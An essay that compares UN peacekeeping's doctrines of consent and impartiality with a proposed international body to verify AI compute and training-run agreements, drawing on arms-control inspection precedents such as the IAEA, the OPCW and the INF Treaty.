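# What UN peacekeeping's impartiality doctrine suggests for an international AI monitoring body

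## Peace operations and the proposals for an AI monitor

A United Nations peace operation is a field mission, armed or unarmed, that the UN sends to monitor or support a ceasefire or a peace settlement. The practice began in 1948, when the first UN military observers went to the Middle East, and over the next sixty years the UN launched more than sixty missions. The UN Charter does not explicitly provide for them. The missions and their doctrine of consent, impartiality and limited force developed case by case.

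An AI monitor would be an international body that checks whether states and companies keep agreed rules on AI development or on the use of compute (the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the processing done on them). No such body exists. If states create one, its staff will depend on the cooperation of the parties they watch, as peacekeepers do, and the record of peace operations provides some detailed evidence of the effects of that dependence.

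### How a peace operation comes about

The Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security, creates the mission. According to UN Peacekeeping, officials first consult the prospective host government, the other parties to the conflict and the states that might contribute troops, and the UN Secretariat usually sends a technical team to assess conditions. The Secretary-General then gives the Council a report with options for the mission's size and a first estimate of its cost. According to the United Nations' *Role of the Security Council*, Council members ask, among other things, whether a ceasefire is in place, whether the parties have committed themselves to a political settlement and whether the mission can be given a precise mandate, which is a written list of its tasks and powers. If the answers satisfy them, they adopt a resolution containing the mandate. The General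 Assembly approves the money.

The UN also negotiates a status-of-forces agreement with the host state. This agreement covers the mission's freedom of movement, the legal immunities of its personnel and the import of its supplies. In practice, much of the access the agreement grants depends on the host's soldiers at checkpoints, its customs officers and the officials who issue visas.

The UN has no army, so member states contribute soldiers, police and military observers, who wear their national uniforms with a blue helmet or beret. The civilian staff are international civil servants. A head of mission, usually a Special Representative of the Secretary-General, runs the operation. The Secretary-General reports regularly to the Security Council, which renews, changes or ends the mandate.

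Missions differ greatly in size and ambition. In the oldest kind, the unarmed observer mission, a small group of officers watches a ceasefire line from fixed posts, on patrol or from the air, investigates complaints and reports violations. Armed peacekeepers first deployed in 1956 and have often served as a buffer between two armies. This traditional work is meant to reassure each side that the other is not using the ceasefire to gain a military advantage.

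After the Cold War the Council turned increasingly to civil wars, and the missions it created for them have far more tasks. They combine soldiers, police and civilians, who may disarm fighters, help to run elections, rebuild courts, investigate human rights abuses and protect civilians under imminent threat. The mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is one example, and the mission that left Mali in 2023 was another. An AI monitor would look much more like an observer mission, with few staff, no weapons and a short list of things to check. The large missions are still useful, mainly as evidence of what happens to a monitor's access as it takes on more tasks.

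*United Nations Peacekeeping Operations: Principles and Guidelines* (United Nations, 2008), better known as the Capstone Doctrine, sets out three principles that apply to all UN peacekeeping missions. They are "consent of the parties", "impartiality" in the mission's dealings with those parties, and "non-use of force except in self-defence and defence of the mandate".

Under the doctrine, the main parties consent by committing themselves to a political process and accepting a mission that supports it. Their acceptance gives the mission the political and physical freedom to work. A party that later restricts this freedom can cause what the doctrine calls a "de facto withdrawal of consent", even if it never asks the mission to leave. Impartiality means that the mission carries out its mandate "without favour or prejudice to any party", but it "should not be confused with neutrality or inactivity".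 How far this distinction goes in practice has long been disputed. The third principle allows force at the tactical level, with the Council's authorisation, but only as a last resort. It separates peacekeeping from peace enforcement, which can involve military force at the strategic level and does not need the main parties' consent.

UN Peacekeeping's public version, *Principles of peacekeeping*, still repeats much of the 2008 text word for word. UN trainers also still teach all three principles to peacekeepers (United Nations, *Principles of UN Peacekeeping*, 2026).

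### What an AI monitor would check

Verification means checking by evidence whether a party keeps an agreed rule. Proposals for verifying AI concentrate on things around the model that an outsider can count or document, because outsiders cannot yet reliably inspect the model itself to see what it can do and whether it is safe. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a group of independent scientists, reports that techniques for reading the inner workings of advanced models are too weak to give another party reliable answers. Many properties of a model are hard to verify even for the company that built it.

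The first of these is hardware. States or companies would declare how many AI chips they own, where the chips are and how much power they draw, and the monitor would compare these declarations with other evidence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives several reasons for starting here. Advanced AI needs enormous amounts of compute, and the amount used in training roughly doubled every six months in the decade before the brief. Large clusters of chips are physical objects housed in large buildings, which makes them far easier to find than data or code. And a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a monitor with access to its sales records would have a fair idea of how many exist.

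Training runs come next. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. An agreement could set a threshold and require notice of every run above it. The size follows from four quantities:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds of running time

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% of capacity for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). The total is about 10^25 operations. An inspector who knows the number and type of chips at a site can work out the largest training run the site could complete in a given time. But the inspector cannot tell from the chip count whether such a run took place, because the same chips can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next.

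The Board therefore describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model. The company that supplies the compute would check for this notification before granting access to its machines. At first, the rule would cover only large training runs. The Board considers the scheme technically feasible and leaves the politics aside. It also notes that compute checks in general can be evaded, since smugglers can divert chips before anyone installs them and developers can rent capacity in a country outside the system.

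Before a model's release, the monitor might also check whether the company ran the safety tests it promised, whether it ran them on the model it intends to release, and what the results were. The Board counts compliance with safety-testing protocols among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. This is more intrusive than counting chips, however, because the evidence is inside the company, alongside the secrets it most wants to protect.

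The Board names four methods for all of this: human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware mechanisms, and legal protection for whistleblowers. It is an open question who should employ the auditors and whether the technical methods could one day make them unnecessary.

### International oversight in December 2026

Existing arrangements fall well short of this. The most prominent recent initiative came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he asked member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Guterres wants it ready within a year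 (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). On 24 November he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that companies must be accountable too (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

The call does not specify who would exercise oversight, over which sites, or with what right of entry. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so most of the year he has set will pass under a successor.

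The UN has two newer bodies for AI, and neither is an inspectorate. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments. It first met in July 2026, and by Guterres's count 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It synthesises existing research in annual reports and has no mandate to collect evidence at companies' sites.

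Even so, the UN AI panel's creation set off an argument about independence that an AI monitor would face again. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes it in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, while the richer states of the Global North fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both camps wanted to keep the technology companies at a distance, but Oweke points out that four of the forty experts work mainly for large US technology firms.

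The United States and China have their own channel, which began with their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, that dialogue ended with the change of US administration, and no official successor followed for two years. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start again (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Their September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but the two governments made parallel announcements. They said they had established a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and had agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

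US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that the dialogue will cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, a subject close to what an AI monitor would check. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Such a channel carries only what each government chooses to report and gives neither a way to check the other. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

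The European Union has gone furthest in law. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission holds these powers as a regulator of companies that want to sell in the EU. An AI monitor would not control access to a market, and it would have to deal with governments as well as companies.

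### How far the comparison holds

Peacekeeping is a useful comparison because an AI monitor would probably share its basic weakness, dependence on the host's cooperation. Peacekeeping observers cannot force their way to a site. They need the host's permission to enter the country, travel and bring in equipment, and they often need its help to stay safe. An AI inspector would need visas, a site pass, access to records and someone to explain them. The company that runs the site would be a second host, and either it or the state could stop an inspection. The purpose is also similar. Like the parties to a ceasefire, rivals who suspect each other of racing ahead want some assurance that their own restraint will not give the other side an advantage.

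The comparison is weak in several places. Data centres are guarded industrial sites with good roads, so they present little of the physical danger that keeps peacekeeping patrols in camp and that hosts can use as a pretext for keeping them there. The hosts are also much stronger. Many peace operations work in states impoverished by war, which the Council can pressure, whereas the two leading AI powers are permanent members of the Council and can veto its resolutions. The AI companies are themselves so powerful that Guterres speaks of a shift of power from states to "a small number of companies and persons".

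A military observer with binoculars can tell that a tank has crossed a line. An inspector in a data centre can tell much less by looking, because the racks, cables and cooling pipes look much the same whatever the chips are computing.

Another difference is that peacekeepers normally arrive after the parties have agreed on something. The Council's checklist begins with a ceasefire and a commitment to a settlement, whereas the major powers have not yet agreed on any AI limit for a monitor to verify. The third principle, on the use of force, also doesn't carry over easily, because an AI monitor would have no soldiers. The nearest equivalent to force might be cutting off a violator's supply of chips, which is conceivable because others can withhold compute, but not data or algorithms. But the states and companies that control the supply would make that decision.

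For these reasons weapons inspectorates are the closer comparison. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does comparable work on chemicals. Both send small technical teams into working plants in functioning states to compare what they find with the states' declarations, and both have to respect industrial and military secrets. They have an advantage that an AI monitor would lack, because uranium and nerve agents leave physical traces that a laboratory can identify, whereas a finished computation leaves little beyond a record of electricity use and whatever records the operator keeps. Peace operations add long experience with hosts that accepted monitors and later regretted it.

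That experience includes four well-documented problems. First, consent tends to erode during a deployment, which the Stimson Center's *Executive Summary and Recommendations* treats as a central difficulty for missions and their mandates. Second, hosts manipulate what monitors can do and see. The Stimson Center's *UN Peacekeeping and Host State Consent* explains that hosts obstruct a mission's movements or activities when, for example, it reports on abuses by government forces or supports a peace agreement that the government no longer wants. Third, a mission's tasks grow beyond those the parties first accepted, and this mandate creep gives hosts further reasons to obstruct. Fourth, impartiality is hard to sustain under such pressure, because a mission may lose access if it names a violator and credibility if it keeps quiet.

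## What impartiality means: equal distance or equal rules

A monitor under pressure from its host needs to know what impartiality requires, and peacekeepers have disagreed about that for decades. Some take it to mean keeping the same distance from every party, without favouring any or judging between them. Others take it to mean holding every party to the same rules, even when one party breaks them far more often and so receives most of the criticism. The UN began with equal distance and moved to equal rules around 2000. An AI monitor would face the same choice as soon as it had to decide how many inspections to carry out in each country.

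### Equal distance

The doctrine of equal distance developed in Egypt after Israel, Britain and France attacked the country in the autumn of 1956. The UN General Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the UN Emergency Force, the first armed peacekeeping force. Its troops first stood between the Anglo-French and Egyptian armies near the Suez Canal, then moved across Sinai to the armistice line between Egypt and Israel as the Israeli army withdrew.

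Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld drew the lessons two years later in the United Nations' *Summary study of the experience derived from the establishment and operation* (1958). He recalled that the force was not meant "to influence the military balance in the present conflict", and through it the political balance between the parties, or to be used "so as to prejudge the solution of the controversial questions involved". Its soldiers could return fire, including against anyone who tried to drive them from their positions, but they could never take the initiative in using arms. Hammarskjöld also said that UN personnel must not take part in a country's internal conflicts.

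He held to this even though the General Assembly had already taken a stand on the conflict by demanding that foreign forces leave Egypt. He admitted that the rule would be "a serious limitation" on what UN forces could do. He accepted it because he believed the UN could draw on member states for men and equipment only if it promised not to use them to impose a political outcome.

*'Impartial' Use of Force in United Nations Peacekeeping* (Yamashita, 2008) says that in this period impartiality and neutrality both meant keeping an equal distance from the parties. For the same reason, peacekeepers kept their use of force to a minimum, because force is usually directed against one of the parties. Hammarskjöld wrote in 1957 that peacekeepers use force impartially only if they do not impose one side's position on a disputed political or legal question.

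The early observer missions worked similarly. Officers of the UN Truce Supervision Organization watched the ceasefire in Palestine and supported a joint Egyptian-Israeli commission that investigated incidents and complaints. An observer who reported that a patrol had crossed the line was making a small judgment. This was compatible with equal distance because Egypt and Israel had agreed on the line themselves, and the observer was not judging who deserved the land on either side of it. Hammarskjöld described the aim in Egypt as strict compliance by both states with their armistice agreement. As long as a mission watched one short agreement that bound both armies in much the same way, the two readings of impartiality rarely led to different conduct.

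### Equal rules

Keeping an equal distance from all sides and applying the same rules to them proved to be different things in the civil wars of the 1990s. The Security Council sent missions with long lists of tasks and too few troops into countries where the fighting had not really stopped. In 1994 a small UN force was in Rwanda when the genocide began, and the Council cut its numbers within weeks. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a town that the Council had declared a safe area, and killed about 8,000 men and boys. Equal distance was little help to peacekeepers in these places because, as Yamashita puts it, the principle gave them a rationale only for "what not to do".

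In 2000 a panel under Lakhdar Brahimi, a former foreign minister of Algeria, reviewed the failures in what became known as the Brahimi report (United Nations, 2000). The panel redefined impartiality as adherence to the UN Charter and to the objectives of a mandate rooted in it. It distinguished this from "neutrality or equal treatment of all parties in all cases for all time", which it said could amount to appeasement. The panel argued that the parties to a conflict sometimes consist "not of moral equals but of obvious aggressors and victims". It attributed the scale of the genocide in Rwanda partly to the failure to use or reinforce the UN force that was already there. It also wrote that continuing to treat a party that is plainly violating a peace agreement like the others is ineffective at best and at worst "may amount to complicity with evil", a judgment that the Humanitarian Practice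 Network's *The Brahimi report* repeats.

The Capstone Doctrine of 2008 put the same idea more mildly. The version on UN missions' websites compares a peace operation to a good referee, who "is impartial, but will penalize infractions". The mission should keep up good relations with the parties but not hold back "for fear of misinterpretation or retaliation". Holding back may damage its credibility and legitimacy, and may even lead a party to withdraw its consent.

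This last argument almost reverses Hammarskjöld's. He expected a force that pressed for a particular outcome to lose the cooperation it depended on, while the Capstone Doctrine predicts the same for a force that lets violations pass. Both are predictions about how governments behave, and either may be right in a given case.

Equal rules bring their own problems. A referee needs a rulebook, but the Brahimi panel warned that the Security Council often reaches consensus by making its mandates less specific, and different parts of a mission then interpret the same text differently. Yamashita also finds gaps in the panel's definition of impartiality. The definition applies to "such operations", which suggests that some other kind of impartiality governs traditional missions, but the panel never describes one. The Charter contains both the principle of non-interference in a state's affairs and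 the Council's power to override it, so loyalty to the Charter can be a reason for action or for restraint. In Yamashita's view, the comparison with a referee leaves open how a mission should respond to a foul and how that response fits with the even-handedness the doctrine also requires.

Yamashita collects definitions of impartiality from other writers, and they differ widely. For Patrick Cammaert, a general who commanded UN troops, an impartial peacekeeper judges the situation and takes charge. The political scientist John Ruggie defined impartiality more narrowly, as responding to violations of agreements or mandates without prior bias. For the peacekeeping scholar Jane Boulden, any Council decision that helps or harms one party departs from impartiality. Ruggie's definition suits an AI monitor best. The monitor would have no troops with which to take charge, and under Boulden's definition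 it could never publish a finding that harmed one party, which would leave it with nothing to report.

The Humanitarian Practice Network argues that peacekeeping is political by definition, because peacekeepers deploy under resolutions that governments have agreed. Even a mission that applies its mandate with perfect consistency can still be carrying out the wishes of the states that wrote it.

The UN first put the new reading into practice in Sierra Leone. A mission deployed there in 1999 to help carry out a peace agreement between the government and a rebel group, the Revolutionary United Front (RUF). In May 2000 the rebels attacked the peacekeepers and took hostages. That August the Council authorised the mission to "decisively counter the threat of RUF attack", which made the group a named opponent of the UN force. Yamashita regards this open break with neutrality as an exception, since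 most later mandates allowed force without naming an enemy. The Council also had a justification it often lacks, because the rebels had broken an agreement they had signed.

### Practice since 2000

Equal rules proved hard to apply in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The political scientist Emily Paddon Rhoads studied the UN mission there for *Taking Sides in Peacekeeping* (2016). She found that despite an apparent consensus on impartiality, people disagreed deeply about what it required, particularly once it had come to include human rights and the protection of civilians. She concluded that trying to enforce it had, in some cases, in effect made UN troops one warring party among many.

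In his 2025 article *UN Peacekeeping and Impartiality*, Karlsrud goes further and argues that peacekeeping no longer follows the principle in practice. He cites mandates to "neutralize" armed groups in Congo and to counter terrorists in Mali, as well as the UN's support office in Somalia, which has supplied African Union troops fighting on the government's side against the Islamist group al-Shabaab. In his view, such work has made the UN a party to these conflicts both in the eyes of local people and in law, which makes its soldiers lawful targets. UN headquarters meanwhile describes impartiality as its strongest asset. One of the sixteen UN officials he interviewed in New York told him that the three principles were "not open for debate among member states".

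Sixteen interviews at headquarters are good evidence of how officials talk about the principle, but much weaker evidence of how missions behave in the field. The mandates Karlsrud cites are public, however, and Bardalai (2022) also finds a "huge gap" between the theory and practice of peacekeeping's principles.

Karlsrud's cases do not quite show that equal rules fail, however. In Congo, Mali and Somalia, the Council instructed the UN to fight one side or to supply the other, and a mission that faithfully carries out such an instruction will be partisan however scrupulous its staff. His own remedy addresses what the Council asks for. He would allow UN support to such coalitions only if the host government had come to power through free and fair elections, the troops were operating outside their own countries, and a robust system of human rights accountability was in place.

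The UN recently had an opportunity to revise the principle. In the Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024, member states asked for a review of all forms of peace operations. The United Nations' *Review on the future of all forms of UN peace operations* (2026) records that Secretary-General Guterres submitted the result on 20 August 2026. He presented it to the General Assembly six days later and listed "impartiality and respect for the Charter and international law" among the principles it reaffirms, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing by the Secretary-General*. That pairing is close to the Brahimi panel's definition of impartiality. He also insisted that peacekeepers should deploy only where there is a peace agreement or at least a robust ceasefire, which would give every mission an agreed text to apply.

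The delegations in that debate disagreed over standards, but none needed to dispute the word "impartiality." Morocco, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, reaffirmed all three principles, and China also wanted missions to uphold their core principles. But Russia's delegate complained that the UN had treated host states as objects on which to impose alien standards, while the Dutch delegate asked that missions keep their human rights staff. A government that rejects the standards will see a mission that applies them evenly as biased, however carefully the mission works in the field.

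The review does little to settle this. It proposes formal agreements among the Council, the UN Secretariat and each host, setting out their responsibilities to each other. The Institute for Security Studies' *UN peace operations review may struggle to deliver for Africa* doubts that such agreements would work, because they would put the host's interests first, and says the review leaves the "crisis of consent" largely unaddressed. Chen (2026), in *A Start, Not an End*, calls the review a defence of existing approaches and notes that it has no timelines or follow-up process. For now the 2008 doctrine still applies, so impartiality continues to mean equal rules.

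### Twelve inspections for two states

To see what the choice would mean for an AI monitor, suppose that two rival states have agreed to let it inspect any site with more than a certain amount of compute. State A has 40 of these sites and State B has 8. The monitor can carry out 12 inspections a year, and it chooses the sites by lot so that no official can pick targets.

A monitor aiming for equal distance would probably send six inspections to each state. Each of A's 40 sites would then have a 15% chance of a visit in a given year, and each of B's 8 sites would have a 75% chance. A monitor that applies the same rule to every site would give all 48 the same 25% chance, which means ten inspections in A and two in B.

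The two schemes also produce different records of violations. Assume that in both states one site in twenty breaks the rules each year, and that an inspector who visits such a site always notices. Over ten years there will be about 20 breaches in A and 4 in B, and on average the monitor will find the following:

| Scheme | Inspections a year (A / B) | Chance of a visit per site (A / B) | Breaches found in A over ten years | Breaches found in B over ten years |
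|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 6 / 6 | 15% / 75% | 3 of 20 | 3 of 4 |
| Equal chance | 10 / 2 | 25% / 25% | 5 of 20 | 1 of 4 |

Equal numbers of inspections produce a record that looks balanced, with three breaches in each state, but only because the monitor has missed 17 of the 20 in State A. State B would have good reason to object, because its companies are five times as likely as A's to be inspected and it learns much less about A than A learns about it.

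State A complains about the other scheme because it receives ten of the twelve inspections, which disrupt its companies and expose their secrets. After ten years, the monitor has announced five breaches in A and one in B. A newspaper reader would conclude that A cheats more, although the companies in both states comply equally well.

Equal chance seems to me too generous a name for something that depends on the unit, and the unit is easy to argue about.

 

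Suppose each of B's sites holds five times as many chips as each of A's. A larger site can support a larger training run, so the monitor might reasonably make the chance of a visit proportional to the number of chips. Every chip then counts equally, and each state gets six inspections, the same as if the monitor had divided the inspections equally between them. Once the states know how many sites each has and how large they are, either can find a defensible principle for the result it prefers.

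The parties would therefore have to fix the rule in some detail in the agreement, before they declare their sites. They would need to define a site, because a state could otherwise split one large data centre into several or merge several into one, whichever suited it. They would also need to provide for growth in the number of sites. If A built 20 more sites and the budget stayed at twelve inspections a year, the chance of a visit would fall from 25% to about 18% at every site, and the monitor would need 17 inspections a year to restore it.

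Under such a rule, giving each site or chip an equal chance of inspection serves the agreement's purpose better than giving each state an equal number of inspections. Each state accepts inspections to learn whether the other is keeping its word, so they should be allocated according to where violations could happen. If the parties chose to count sites, A would still receive most of the visits, and the monitor could answer A's complaints only by pointing to the formula A had signed.

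### A threshold that only one state reaches

A fixed formula does not help if the rule affects only one side. Suppose the agreement requires notice and inspection of every training run above 10^27 operations, and only State A's companies do runs that large. The monitor applies the same text in the same way to both states, yet every notice, inspection and finding concerns State A.

This is a serious problem by Hammarskjöld's standard, because the arrangement affects the balance between the rivals by slowing the leader while the follower catches up. A defender of equal rules would reply that a speed limit also restrains only those with fast cars, and that A agreed to it. That reply is sound with regard to the monitor's conduct, but it leaves A with a grievance much like the one in Karlsrud's cases, where the partiality lay in the mandate. The monitor could not remedy this by going easy on A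 or searching for something to criticise in B, because either would make its own conduct partial.

The negotiators could also require B to declare its chips and accept inspections, even while it has no large runs to report, because the monitor cannot otherwise know that B's runs are below the threshold. A would then get something in return for its own openness.

They would also have to decide whether the threshold changes over time. If B's largest run were a quarter of the permitted size and kept doubling every six months, as the largest training runs did in the decade before the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, B would reach a fixed threshold in about a year, and the rule would then bind both states. If the threshold rose at the same rate, B would stay below it, and the rule would bind only A for as long as the agreement lasted.

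## Who should inspect: an international body or the parties themselves

After signing an agreement on inspections, the parties still have to decide whose employees will carry them out. They can use an institutional inspectorate, whose inspectors work for an international organisation, or party-on-party inspection, in which each state sends its own officials to the other's sites. Either way, outsiders do the checking. Existing rules in the EU, the United States and China require AI developers to report on their own systems, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board says such self-reporting "does not replace the need for external oversight".

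Work on AI verification often leaves open whether an international body or the parties themselves should inspect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, does not cover how the US and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Peace operations don't settle the question either, because the UN normally borrows its observers from countries outside the conflict. Most of the evidence comes from arms control, where states have tried both models.

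### The case for an international inspectorate

If every state in an agreement inspects every other, n states need n × (n − 1) inspecting relationships. Two states need two, but twenty need 380, each with its own visas, escorts and disputes. An international inspectorate would need only twenty, one with each state. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari make this point in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* after comparing inspection arrangements in 33 arms control treaties. They argue that two parties can manage mutual inspection, but that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate.

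They also argue that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. If American inspectors announced that a Chinese company had trained a model above an agreed limit, Beijing would answer that the US wants to slow Chinese AI, and other governments would have no independent way to decide whom to believe. A small state without AI specialists would have to rely on what larger powers told it, whereas an international inspectorate could give every member the same report.

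International inspectorates already work on a large scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does its work with about 100 inspectors.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would set safety standards, monitor compliance, promote AI research and share the benefits. Under a linked agreement, countries without a certified system of AI regulation could not import the most advanced chips, which would give states a strong reason to join. The agency would develop in five phases. National AI safety institutes would test new models, then share data and methods through a network, and governments would agree on common standards at AI summits.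 Monitoring would begin by comparing companies' published policies, the regulations and independent findings, and by trialling remote monitoring, with data centre inspections coming last.

The IAEA also grew slowly. Its first safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. It now carries out intrusive inspections, and 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. Like the IAEA, the agency Belfield proposes would inspect individual companies and facilities. A 2023 proposal for an International AI Organization would instead certify whole jurisdictions, so the international body would judge each government's regulator rather than inspect companies and their chips itself.

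Critics of the IAEA comparison object that governments do not agree on the danger, that software is intangible and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that tests of new models will provide evidence about the danger, that training takes huge amounts of equipment and energy, and that most assessments rate the IAEA a success. Two years later, Trump and Xi still disagree on whether to regulate AI at all, so the hope that evidence would bring agreement looks weaker.

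Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a more detailed design with three layers. They model its institutions on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry, and its remote monitoring on the organisation that uses 337 facilities to detect nuclear tests. The primary layer is a Global AI Monitoring Network, which would collect power-grid data, semiconductor export records, patterns of cloud use and any telemetry that companies volunteer. The second layer is on-site inspection, routinely at the largest facilities and elsewhere when the network showed an anomaly or a member state asked. The third is challenge inspection, which certain anomalies in the compute data would trigger automatically, without an accusation from any state. The trigger is automatic because states have tended not to invoke formal challenges against a violator with a powerful patron.

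Suppose a data centre has declared enough chips to draw 50 megawatts, but the grid operator's records show it drawing 90 megawatts for three months. If an inspection required a formal accusation, nothing would happen until a government complained, whereas under this design the discrepancy itself would trigger an inspection. The threshold would need to be high enough that faulty meters and new cooling plants didn't trigger inspections, but low enough that a cheat couldn't hide much by staying just under it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave that calibration to later work. A government that controls its grid company could also alter the records before the network received them.

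### The case for rivals inspecting each other

The numerical case for an inspectorate is much weaker if only two states matter. Belfield expects that oversight of the most advanced AI can focus on five to ten of the biggest companies, and most of the likely candidates are American or Chinese. Mutual inspection appeals to two rivals because each government can believe what its own officials have seen.

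The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Article XI gave each side the right to inspect sites in the other's territory and in the countries that hosted the missiles. For thirteen years, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, where the first 22 arrived on 2 July 1988.

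This symmetry gave each host a reason to treat the other side's inspectors well, because its own inspectors could be mistreated in return. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes reciprocal treatment of inspectors as a significant issue in the early meetings at the factory, since Soviet inspectors were already working in Utah. The inspectors made two originals of every report, one for each side.

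The two sides did not always make equal numbers of inspections, however. When they checked each other's initial declarations in 1988, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while Soviet teams made 31 inspections at 21 American sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The superpowers thus allocated these inspections according to where the missiles were, much as the equal-chance scheme would for States A and B.

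The two parties settled disputes over equipment and procedures in a joint commission in Geneva. According to the U.S. Department of State, it met 26 times in thirteen years and agreed on 16 amendments to the inspection arrangements, or about one every ten months. An AI agreement would need revisions at a similar pace. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 are still largely valid. Two parties can usually amend a procedure faster than an organisation with more than a hundred members.

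But the INF arrangement left gaps. West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria destroyed their own shorter-range missiles after separate national decisions. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, nobody verified the destruction under the treaty's regime or with its methods.

The INF Treaty also had no neutral body to judge disputes over the facts. Its resident inspections ended in 2001, and from at least 2013 the US complained of Russian violations. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists the details the US said it had given Russia about one cruise missile, the 9M729, including the names of the companies that made it and the coordinates of its tests. Russia denied any breach, and the US left the treaty in 2019. A neutral inspectorate might have persuaded other governments sooner,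 but it would have needed American intelligence and Russian permission to visit.

### A draft agreement run by Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply mutual inspection to AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards such AI, though they concede that the political will for this does not exist. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The earlier example of 10,000 chips running for a month would exceed the upper limit tenfold.

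Article III creates an Executive Council, which at first consists of the US and China, and a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General. The Council decides by consensus, appoints the Director-General, and can recall them. Each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

Suppose France joins, and a French company wants to train a model with 10^23 operations, about a week's work for 160 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The steps would be as follows:

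1. Under Article V, France registers every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s within 120 days and updates the register every 90 days. The technical body holds the register and must approve any transfer of chips. Under Article VI, it also coordinates the tracking of new chips from the factory onwards.
2. Under Article IV, France reports the planned run to the technical body and gives it supervised access to the code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the company uses only approved techniques. The run can start only when both countries' inspectors have agreed in writing, and they may not take data or storage devices away.
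3. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause. Article VII also provides for continuous checks on how the chips are used, for example with cameras, resident inspectors and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.
4. Article VIII restricts research that could make such AI easier to build. To verify this, Article IX provides for American and Chinese interviews with researchers and for auditors from the two countries inside high-risk organisations.
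5. Under Article X, the US and China each run their own verification effort, using their intelligence services. The technical body must give both of them all the information it holds, unfiltered.

Article X also commits each party not to interfere with the others' national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, or to use deliberate concealment against them. Scher and colleagues borrow the wording from the 1972 treaty on missile defences. They think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s or the equivalent. *How to Catch a GPU* cautions that this figure rests on a single analysis, which does not establish how small a detectable site could be.

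A party that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection. The Council must approve it by consensus, and the inspected state then has 24 hours to grant access. Both the requesting and the inspected state must accept the inspectors, and no state has to allow more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

The technical body also tests models, receives whistleblowers' reports and proposes changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, its Director-General can change the thresholds for 30 days. Despite these duties, the body resembles a joint secretariat more than an independent inspectorate, because the two powers control its leadership and can overrule it.

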